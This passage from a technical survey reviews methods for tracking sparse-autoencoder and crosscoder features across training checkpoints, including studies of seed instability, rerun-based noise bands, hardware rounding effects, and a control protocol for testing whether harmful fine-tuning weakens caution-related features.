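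### Many checkpoints of pretraining

The two main studies of crosscoders across training checkpoints both concern pretraining, which usually changes a model far more than fine-tuning does. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. They took 20 of the checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps, when they expected the fastest changes.

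Although the crosscoder shared one code across 32 checkpoints, it explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as an SAE trained only on that checkpoint, with a similar number of active latents.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the length of a decoder vector reflects the strength of a feature. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether the latent was active. The probes made larger errors where the decoder vectors were shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using length as a measure of strength, although the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself.

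Some features existed in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000. After forming, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature counted as present at a checkpoint if its vector there was at least 30% as long as its longest vector at any checkpoint.

Feature directions changed sharply around step 1,000, leaving a typical feature's new vector almost perpendicular to its old one, and then rotated more gradually. A dictionary frozen before this sharp change would have been useless after it, but the crosscoder could connect the two periods because its latents responded to the same tokens in both.

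Ge and colleagues also used the crosscoder to estimate allocated capacity in a real language model. They put the decoder vectors into the same formula as before and added up the capacities of all latents at each checkpoint. The total first fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the number of activation dimensions in Pythia 160M. It was lower in Pythia 6.9B, which they attribute to a dictionary too small for the larger model. The total therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model, and only its changes within one crosscoder are easy to interpret.

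Ge and colleagues' crosscoders sometimes split one feature between several latents over time. Three latents in the largest dictionary all responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own period and then vanished abruptly. Larger dictionaries had more of these latents with similar directions, from three in a dictionary of 6,144 to eight in one of 98,304, but each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one. Ge and colleagues consider this rare and suspect that the feature's activation pattern had changed slightly. Researchers studying degradation should therefore check whether a latent that suddenly disappears has been replaced at the same checkpoint by one with a similar direction.

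Complete shrinkage may also have affected their results. Their penalty differs from plain L1 but still depends on the decoder lengths. It rises steeply for weak latents and levels off for strong ones, so it could push a weak feature's vector towards zero. Latent scaling could test for this at each checkpoint.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) extends the idea from activations to weights. It fits crosscoders to the output layers of Pythia and OLMo 2 models across pretraining, using 32 checkpoints for each Pythia model.

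### Measuring whether the model uses a feature

A long decoder vector shows that a model encodes a feature, but not that later layers use it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured each latent's effect on a task. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models of about 1 billion parameters. They chose the checkpoints by looking for large changes in accuracy on grammar tests and in the similarity of whole activations.

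The tests asked the model to choose between a correct and an incorrect verb form. The score m is the log probability of the wrong form minus that of the correct one. The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the change in m when its value is set to zero, so a positive effect means that the latent was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients and converted them into shares, the relative indirect effect (RelIE):

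RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|

If a latent has effects of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 at three checkpoints, its shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In Pythia 1B, a latent for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same checkpoints. Overall, influence shifted from latents for particular word fragments to latents for broader grammatical categories. New influential latents kept appearing after accuracy levelled off.

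The shares leave out the sign and total size of the effects, which both matter for degradation. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next gets 0.5 for both, and effects of 0.8 and 0.8 give the same shares as effects of 0.01 and 0.01. Researchers should report the original effects alongside the shares.

The faults of the L1 penalty, which these crosscoders used, still affect RelIE. If shrinkage reduces a latent's vector to zero at one checkpoint, removing the latent there changes nothing, so its share there is zero even if the model still uses the feature.

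The dictionary was also worse when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Replacing activations with reconstructions usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2, but for distant checkpoints the increase was about 0.35 and more latents were dead. Fine-tuning checkpoints should usually be easier to cover with one dictionary, because they differ less.

### What exists for fine-tuning?

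No published study appears to have trained a single crosscoder on a closely spaced series of fine-tuning checkpoints from a language model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, where they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and data for both. They saved a checkpoint every 0.2 epochs but trained a separate crosscoder to compare each one with the base model.

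At each checkpoint, Shi, Han and colleagues selected the 50 latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. These sets overlapped heavily between checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, but hardly at all during most of reinforcement learning. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly creates a stable set of specialised features, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

The study's design may also explain the low overlap. Reinforcement learning produced few latents that were strongly specific to the new model, so small differences between crosscoders could determine which ones ranked in the top 50. The paper notes that latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. Its crosscoders also use the L1 penalty, so some latents that look specific to supervised fine-tuning may be artefacts. To compare the two final models, the paper uses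 one crosscoder trained on the base model and both fine-tuned versions. This gives all three models the same latent numbering but leaves out the intermediate checkpoints.

A shared code also hides activation shift, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new activation pattern. Suppose the base model activates a direction only for French text, and the fine-tuned model also activates it for harmful requests. The crosscoder can use one shared latent for French text and another, with a vector only in the fine-tuned model, for harmful requests. The second latent would look like a new feature even though its direction is old. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation.

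Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, developed a way to read each model's latents separately. They studied fine-tuning in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. Their crosscoder covered the student before and after training, as well as the teacher.

The "swap readout" measures a latent for one student by putting that student's activation into both student inputs, while the teacher's input stays the same throughout. Leaving the other student's input empty is unreliable because the two students' activations are so similar that training fixes only the sum of their encoder weights, and the split between them stays close to its random starting point. For example, suppose a latent's weights are 0.9 for the old student and 0.1 for the new one, and the relevant activations are 2 and 2.2. Reading each student alone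 gives 1.8 and 0.22, which falsely suggests that the latent collapsed in the new student. The swap readout gives 2 and 2.2.

With this method, Yu and colleagues found no latent that went from being active at least ten times in 3 million tokens before training to never being active afterwards, or the reverse. In their three experiments, the activation frequency of between 98.2% and 99.6% of frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. About one in ten of the latents active on a given token differed after training, so latents can keep similar overall frequencies while some become active on different tokens. In one experiment, a latent for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training.

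The swap readout also reconstructed students left out of the crosscoder's training about as well as those included in it. This suggests that researchers could follow a fine-tuning run with less compute by training a crosscoder on a few checkpoints and using it to read the others. For those other checkpoints, though, the crosscoder works like a frozen dictionary, so a feature that existed only between the chosen checkpoints would have no latent of its own.

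### Five tasks in a Vision Transformer

Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to look for the fading, overlap and misalignment that their theory describes. They trained a small six-layer Vision Transformer on five tasks in sequence, using images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The model first learned to separate dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, and so on, with a new output layer (head) for each task. They repeated the training with four random seeds.

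After the last task, they trained one crosscoder per seed on the five saved models. Each crosscoder had a dictionary of 192 latents, six active at a time, for activations of 128 numbers. For every task, they selected the five latents that best predicted the labels and that the task's head relied on most, then followed those latents' decoder vectors through the other models.

In the penultimate layer, accuracy on old tasks fell, while capacity calculated with all vectors scaled to length 1 stayed mostly stable. This is evidence against overlap. The vectors usually grew while the model learned their task and shrank afterwards, which suggests fading. However, the first task's vectors grew again during the second task. The labels depended on the latents in a similar way in both tasks, which also matches the theory.

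The old heads responded less strongly to the selected latents over time. To test whether rotation was responsible, Masip and colleagues built new heads from the current decoder vectors, weighted by each latent's original importance. If rotation were the only problem, this should have restored accuracy. It did so for the first task but hardly helped the others. They conclude that fading explains most of the accuracy loss and the weaker response.

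This conclusion needs a further test, because uniform fading would rarely change which class scores higher, just as it leaves a probe's AUC intact. Fading lowers accuracy only if some features fade more than others, or if noise, interference or fixed offsets become large relative to the features. The rebuilt head also depends on how well a few latents describe the model, so training a new head directly on the final activations would show more reliably how much information remained. The crosscoder's training also included a small L1 penalty, which could have exaggerated the fading by shrinking weak vectors further.

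Other layers and training conditions gave different results. Two earlier layers gained capacity as the model learned new tasks, and their vectors grew longer. When all tasks shared one head, vector lengths fell less sharply in the penultimate layer, but overlap increased. Many of the important latents for the first task responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, and they remained active on images from later tasks. A person would therefore not always choose to monitor the features at risk. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not test how much the results depend on the crosscoder.

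### Frozen, refitted or shared?

The table compares the three kinds of dictionary.

| | Frozen | Refitted | Shared (crosscoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest, especially if a public SAE exists | One short refit per checkpoint | Highest, since training uses all checkpoints at once |
| Adding a later checkpoint | Immediate | One more refit | New training, unless the swap readout is accurate enough |
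| What identifies a feature over time | Its direction | The latent's number | The tokens on which it is active |
| New features | Mixtures of old latents, or residual | Can get a latent | Can get a latent, with vectors near zero at earlier checkpoints |
| Activation shift | Directly measurable | Measurable, but mixed with changes in the SAE | Hidden without the swap readout |
| Known artefacts | Rotation can look like disappearance; small changes can switch latents on or off | Drift from retraining; latents can switch features or become scrambled | Shrinkage, decoupling and splitting over time |

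Training a crosscoder can take far more computation than refitting an SAE at each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens, which each of 32 checkpoints had to process, for a total of about 26 billion. The refitting schedule that Xu and colleagues used for Pythia 410M would need about 725 million tokens for the same number of checkpoints. A crosscoder also needs more memory during training. An SAE with 16,384 latents for activations of 1,152 numbers has about 38 million weights, while a crosscoder for 20 such checkpoints has about 755 million, which must be updated together. A chain of refitted SAEs has as many weights in total but trains only one SAE at a time.

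A crosscoder can avoid the drift that the null step measures. Ge and colleagues gave all checkpoints the same starting encoder and decoder weights. If two checkpoints had identical activations, their crosscoder weights would receive identical updates and stay the same, so the crosscoder would show no change between them, whereas a refitted SAE would still change. The choice of latents is still not guaranteed to be reliable, because a second crosscoder with a different random seed could divide the same activations differently.

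Researchers can use a frozen or refitted dictionary to measure features during fine-tuning, but they can't train a crosscoder on the whole run until the last checkpoint exists. The crosscoder is therefore better suited to explaining a change afterwards than to detecting it in time to stop the run.

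## How large must a change be before it exceeds noise?

A measured difference between two checkpoints depends partly on chance. Retraining the dictionary from a different random seed may produce different latents, and repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed changes the model somewhat differently. The null step measures how far refitting moves a dictionary, and a matched control lineage measures the effect of further training, but neither measures how far apart two runs of the same recipe would end up.

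### How much does a dictionary depend on its seed?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight.

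Latents without a good match in another SAE can still have convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it would activate with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who tracked this latent through fine-tuning would be tracking something that a second SAE might not contain.

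Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this dependence for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with decoder similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was 0.75, but most latents had a share near 0 or 1. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if in at most 5%.

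The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share in the main TopK setting at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

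Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents reflect different ways of dividing up the same subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds learned almost exactly the same latents for the 80 features, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had recovered the plane but represented it with different directions.

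In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE also spanned much the same subspace as those of another. This only loosely resembles the artificial case, though, because the subspace's effective dimension was 59–65% of the full activation space (roughly 450 to 500 dimensions), compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

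When tracking features, it is safest to make claims about individual latents only if they are stable, and to follow the unstable ones as a group. This loses little, because removing stable latents from the reconstruction harmed next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stability is also a better check than a high-scoring automatic description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

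### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

Liu's finding that reconstruction settles before the latents do also holds in larger models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched one in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

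Agreement between dictionaries also needs a baseline, because even random directions have a best match. Liu's SAEs eventually reached an average best-match similarity of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the value of about 0.30 for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement in when latents activate improved more slowly.

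SAE training can also amplify very small changes in the activations. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) stored GPT-2's activations for 20 million tokens and trained an SAE on them, then slightly altered the stored activations and trained another SAE with the same seed and data order. Yeung considered only latents that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, and counted a latent as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with those of some latent in the new SAE.

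| What changed | Latents that survived |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| One number, by the smallest possible step | 99.98% |
| One number in a million, by the smallest possible step | 70.5% |
| Every number, rounded to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| The SAE's random seed | 23.0% |

Fine-tuning usually changes activations much more than 16-bit rounding does. In a setup like this one, a new SAE for the fine-tuned model could therefore lose 40% of its latents even if every feature had survived. Lowering the required correlation to 0.7 raised survival from 70.5% to 89.8%, so most of the latents lost to the one-in-a-million change had shifted slightly rather than disappeared.

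Yeung recommends comparing such percentages with a ceiling and a floor measured in the same setup. Retraining on identical data gives the ceiling, and changing the seed gives the floor. The floor rose from 23.0% to 42.3% with ten times as much training. Horn and Elliott's comparison of separately trained SAEs had no such floor.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

A dictionary can score well on benchmarks without having learned the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions did not change. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

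The version with limited movement came close to the trained SAEs. It lost little explained variance, and automatic descriptions of its latents were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for a trained BatchTopK SAE. In one setting, even fixed directions matched a trained SAE at identifying a concept with a single latent, with both scoring 0.70. The SAEs had 73,728 latents, so some will match almost any concept by chance.

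The directions in the version with limited movement are not fully random, because a similarity of 0.8 lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder could learn freely. Completely fixed directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained JumpReLU SAE. They also scored 0.57–0.62 on a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, where trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74. Training the directions therefore improves results, but a good score on a single benchmark is weak evidence of that improvement.

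Benchmark scores also vary between repeated runs. Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on the same SAE. The standard deviation was at most 0.3% of the average score for sparse probing with five latents, 3–6% for SCR, and 16–39% for TPP when the test removed few latents. If the noise is normally distributed, a difference between two single scores is reliable at the 95% level when it exceeds about 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations. An SCR score of 0.30 with 5% noise has a standard deviation of 0.015, so a second score would have to differ by about 0.042.

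In the earlier results on pruned models, the drop in SCR after magnitude pruning was far larger than this noise would explain. The drop in TPP after pruning with Wanda was only 0.012, which could be noise. If the layers vary independently, averaging over nine of them reduces the noise to about a third, which puts the threshold between 0.006 and 0.015.

### Repeating the fine-tuning run

The second source of noise is variation between fine-tuning runs, which would remain even if the dictionary were perfectly reproducible. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by repeating the same fine-tuning recipes with different seeds. Its main model was Qwen3-1.7B, trained to call software functions.

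They compared models through a co-activation graph, which records which latents in one layer tend to be active together with which latents in a later layer. They applied frozen SAEs from the base model to the last token of 500 ordinary texts, at layers 14 and 22. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 50 active at a time. The weight of the edge from latent i in layer 14 to latent j in layer 22 is the average product of their values:

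wᵢⱼ = average over texts x of zᵢ(x) zⱼ(x)

For each text, only the 2,000 largest products count. The graph consists of the 10,000 edges with the largest weights.

The edge-Jaccard distance between the graphs of two models is

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

If 300 of the 10,000 edges differ, the graphs share 9,700 edges out of 10,300, and D is 0.058.

The rerun band is the range of distances between all pairs of runs of the same recipe. A fine-tuned model is outside the band if its distance from the base model is greater than the largest of these distances. Chen and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to each other. The supervised and DPO runs used LoRA, while the GRPO runs updated all the weights.

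| Fine-tuning | Distance between runs | Distance from base model | Models outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
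| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The first row includes one earlier run besides the four that form the band. Supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the graph further than chance differences between runs would, but two runs of the same recipe were still more than half as far apart as either was from the base model. A researcher with only one run would probably attribute to the training data many changes that a second run would not reproduce. DPO was at the edge of its band regardless of the number of steps, and GRPO was within its band.

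A model can change and still fall inside the band. Suppose every run moves the model 1 unit in a common direction and 1 unit in a direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. Each run is then √2 units from the base model, and any two runs are also √2 units apart. No run is outside the band, even though all of them share a real change. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. GRPO did raise accuracy on the training task from 53% to about 89%.

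### The effect of GPU type

Chen and colleagues found that graphs built from the same weights, texts and code also differed between types of GPU, although repeated builds on one type were identical. For the unchanged base model, the distance between graphs built on different types was 0.037. The graphs probably differ because each type of GPU rounds intermediate results differently, which reorders edges close to the 10,000-edge cut-off.

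In their first analysis, Chen and colleagues built many of the graphs on a different type of GPU from the one they used for the base graph. The number of DPO runs outside the band was 0 of 4 at 12 steps, 2 of 4 at 29 and 4 of 4 at 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. After they rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew that interpretation.

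Rounding alone therefore moved the graph about as far as DPO or GRPO did. This may explain why DPO's distance stayed flat when the number of steps increased fivefold. If almost any small disturbance reorders a few hundred edges near the cut-off, the measure cannot distinguish small changes from slightly larger ones. Yeung's SAEs behaved similarly when the stored activations changed.

### How many reruns are enough?

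Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the evidence that a rerun band can provide. If fine-tuning has no effect beyond the variation between runs, and the base model can be treated as one more run, then for k runs:

P(all k runs are outside the band) ≤ 1/(k + 1)

Under these assumptions there are k + 1 interchangeable models. If all the runs are outside the band, the base model is further from every other model than any of those are from one another. At most one model can have this property. If two models, A and B, both had it, then for any third model C, the distance from A to C would have to be both greater and smaller than the distance from B to C. Each model is equally likely to have the property, so the probability that the base model has it is at most 1/(k + 1).

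With four runs, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/5, however large the effect. Reaching the common threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all of which must fall outside the band. Counting the 171 pairs among 19 runs as separate observations does not help, because the pairs are not independent. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues use their distance of 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average pair to describe the size of the effect, not to estimate a probability.

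Twenty repeat runs of supervised fine-tuning, done after the paper was submitted, produced models that were all 0.057 to 0.064 from the base. The 190 pairs of these models were 0.030 to 0.039 apart, giving a limit of 1/21, or 0.048. The separation was clearer in four runs of full fine-tuning, which were 0.308 to 0.319 from the base and 0.095 to 0.126 from each other.

The bound's main weakness is that it assumes the base model is like another run, even though every run starts from it. If the runs scattered independently around the base, they would normally be further from each other than from the base, so the base would rarely stand out from them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a modelling choice and do not claim that the bound is conservative for their measure.

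Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs and avoids this assumption. At 29 steps, all four supervised models were further from the base than all four DPO models. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two separate the groups completely. If the recipes had the same effect, the probability of this result would be at most 2/70, or about 0.029. The recipes differed in learning rate as well as objective, with DPO using a tenth of the rate used for supervised fine-tuning.

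Rounding can also create false precision. Chen and colleagues stored values of a second similarity measure to four decimal places, and the 15 pairs of GRPO runs had only three distinct values among them. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these values made supervised fine-tuning appear 30.7 standard deviations from the average. Chen and colleagues withdrew this figure and now score a measure only if its variation between runs exceeds the rounding step.

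### Did the mechanism change?

The result for supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the trained dictionary. A dictionary of random directions separated the supervised model from the GRPO runs about as well. In the 20-run follow-up, every supervised model was also outside its band by linear CKA, which needs no dictionary. The change is therefore in the activations generally, and the SAE is needed only to identify particular latents.

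Chen and colleagues looked at 138 edges that the base model and all the GRPO models had but the supervised model had lost. Of these, 86 led to a single latent in layer 22, which responded to numbers, spaces and markup and was active on 62% of tokens. The co-activation statistics had changed, but removing the layer-14 latents that feed this latent still affected it at least as strongly in the supervised model as in the base model.

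A larger test, planned in advance, compared the layer-14 latents found only in the supervised model's graph with those found only in the base model's graph. For each of 4,816 new texts, Chen and colleagues replaced one set's contributions with that set's contributions from another text and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Replacing the latents specific to the supervised model changed predictions 12 times as much on average as replacing matched random latents, and 3.5 times as much by the median, so the model does use them.

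If supervised fine-tuning had created a new mechanism from these latents, they should matter more in the supervised model than in the base model. To test this, Chen and colleagues calculated

(effect of SFT latents − effect of base latents) in the supervised model − (the same difference) in the base model

A positive value would be evidence for a new mechanism. The result was −0.016 for graphs of 10,000 edges and −0.027 for graphs of 5,000. Both are clearly below zero but small compared with the total effects of 0.37 and 0.55. For graphs of 2,000 edges, the base-specific latents had less effect than random ones, so the comparison was not valid. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changed the structure of the activations, but they do not conclude that it changed the mechanism.

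### Does reinforcement learning change features less?

The crosscoder comparison by Shi, Han and colleagues suggests that it does, and they saw the same pattern in two Qwen models and in Llama 3.1 8B. But Chen and colleagues point out that Shi, Han and colleagues did not test whether the differences exceed the variation between repeated runs.

Chen and colleagues' results support the ordering. Every supervised model was further from the base model than any GRPO model, even though GRPO updated every weight and ran for more steps. They also cite a separate study of attention heads, which found that supervised fine-tuning disrupted circuits more than reinforcement learning did.

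Tulu 3, a larger training pipeline with a published checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B after each stage, provides similar evidence. Supervised fine-tuning moved the co-activation graph by 0.33, and DPO moved it by a further 0.20. Two reinforcement learning runs then moved it by 0.04 and 0.09, and their graphs differed from each other by 0.10. One checkpoint per stage is not enough to measure how much the graph varies between reruns. The later stages also start from a model that has already learned much of the desired behaviour, which may partly explain why they moved the graph less.

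The ordering is therefore plausible for typical recipes, though learning rate, data and training length could account for part of it. The claim that reinforcement learning leaves features nearly intact is much less certain, because a change shared by all the runs could lie within the band. Shi, Han and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising features during training is weaker still, because it depends on separately trained crosscoders. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint with different seeds would show how much of the apparent reorganisation comes from the seeds.

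Some patterns that look like effects of reinforcement learning exist before it begins. In the GRPO model, 1% of the active layer-22 latents received 42.9% of the total edge weight, far more than in a randomly rearranged graph. The figure was already 42.7% in the base model.

### A protocol for ten checkpoints

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on harmful medical advice weakens latents related to caution. Each run saves ten checkpoints, several of them in the first few steps. The controls below start with those that need the least computing power, so the researcher can stop the study before using much of it if an early control fails.

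| Order | Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the texts, latents, measure and main comparison before training | A measure chosen because it gave a striking result |
| 2 | Process all checkpoints on one type of GPU, and process the base model twice | Differences caused by hardware or software |
| 3 | Train several more SAEs on the base model with new seeds, and keep only latents that reappear | Latents that exist in only one dictionary |
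| 4 | Apply the frozen SAE to the first run and check reconstruction at every checkpoint | Readings from a dictionary that no longer fits |
| 5 | Repeat the measurement with a random dictionary | Mistaking a general shift in activations for a change in specific latents |
| 6 | Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds | Differences between runs of the same recipe |
| 7 | Train the same number of models on harmless answers to the same questions | Effects of further training or of the subject itself |
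| 8 | If the study refits SAEs, refit them equally often on the unchanged base model | Drift caused by retraining the dictionary |
| 9 | Suppress the affected latents, and matched random latents, in the base and fine-tuned models | Changes in latents that the model does not use |

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Testing each of the ten checkpoints at the 0.05 level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Dividing the threshold by ten corrects for this, but a rerun band then needs 199 reruns to reach 0.005. Comparing harmful with harmless training needs far fewer runs. Six of each are enough, because the probability that chance alone would completely separate the two groups is at most 2/924, or about 0.002. If the researcher names the last checkpoint as the main comparison in advance, the threshold stays at 0.05 and four runs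 of each are enough.

For example, the average activation of the chosen latents might fall by 18–24% in the four harmful runs and by 6–10% in the four harmless ones. The ranges do not overlap, so the researcher can report a larger fall after harmful training, with p at most 0.029. If the mean falls are 21% and 8%, the harmful answers account for about 13 percentage points of the fall. If the ranges overlap at the third checkpoint, the study has not shown whether the extra loss had begun by then. If suppressing these latents affects the model's answers no more than suppressing random ones, the researcher should report a change in activation, not a loss of caution.

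## How do feature changes line up with what the model can still do?

A feature can change by more than noise would explain without affecting what the model can do, and a model can stop using an ability while the features behind it stay intact. Feature measurements are useful as a warning only if they change before the behaviour does, or at least at the same time.

### Two timescales of forgetting

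In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this timing in small transformers trained on an artificial language, so they knew every rule the models had learned. The language has four levels of hidden symbols. Each symbol expands into two on the level below, so the single symbol at the top produces a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. After pretraining, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This training didn't directly penalise the deleted expansions.

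Luo and colleagues ran three tests at each checkpoint:

- The generation probe measures whether the model still uses the deleted rules. The model writes 8,192 sequences, and the researchers work out which rules produced them. Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions use a rule that is later deleted.
- The representation probe measures whether the model still treats a deleted expansion as equivalent to a kept one. The researchers swap one for the other in a sequence and compare the model's activations near the end. An overlap close to 1 means that the swap makes almost no difference.
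- The in-context test measures whether the model can still interpret the deleted rules. It has to predict the last token of a sequence whose earlier part uses deleted rules, while the token itself follows from kept ones. This is like reading a text in French and continuing it in English.

Use of the deleted rules fell quickly from one half to nearly zero, starting with the lowest level. The overlap and performance on the in-context test stayed close to 1 and to the best possible, respectively, for orders of magnitude more training steps, then deteriorated at about the same time. Between the two declines, the models could read the deleted rules but hardly ever wrote them, even when the prompt was full of them.

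A fall in the overlap doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model could still encode the deleted expansion in some other way. A linear probe gave the same timing, but Luo and colleagues fitted it only to sequences with kept rules, so it has the same limitation. The in-context test is stronger evidence of loss because it measures whether the model can use the information.

### Why do the representations last longer?

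The two stages respond differently to the learning rate, which suggests that they have different causes. The models trained with Adam, a common optimiser that scales each update so that its size is roughly the learning rate η, however small the gradient. If successive updates to a weight point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs vary at random, they partly cancel out, and the distance is about η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

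t ≈ D/η for consistent updates, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random ones.

Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The time until the models stopped using the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until their representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. Tripling the learning rate would therefore bring about the first change in a third of the time and the second in a ninth. This fits an account in which the training signal suppresses the behaviour, while noise in the updates slowly degrades the representations. The theory by Masip and colleagues does not include this slow process.

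Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely under the model. They also tried weight decay and a similar method that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values.

| Change to the training | Use of deleted rules | Representations of deleted rules |
|---|---|---|
| No further push against very unlikely tokens | Falls, then levels off at a small value | Change at the same time as before |
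| Weight decay | Falls as quickly as before | Change earlier if the decay is strong enough |
| Pull towards the pretrained weights | Falls as quickly as before | Change later, or not at all if the pull is strong enough |

Weight decay with coefficient λ acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. If noise would take longer than this to destroy the representations, weight decay destroys them first. Masip and colleagues had predicted such a risk for unused features. The pull towards the pretrained weights shows that a model can permanently lose a behaviour while keeping the representations behind it.

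In the first stage, the time to suppress rules at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions left per symbol. For k = 3, top-level rules took about five times as long as bottom-level ones. Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first gradient, which is smaller for higher levels because their symbols carry less information about any individual token. This explanation assumes that the model learns a new readout from fixed features, which they found to be true only at the lowest level. A version of the model restricted to its original features was slower to suppress the higher-level rules, so features adapt somewhat even in the first stage. The representations are therefore intact only in the sense that the model still represents deleted and kept expansions as equivalent.

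### The same pattern with English and French

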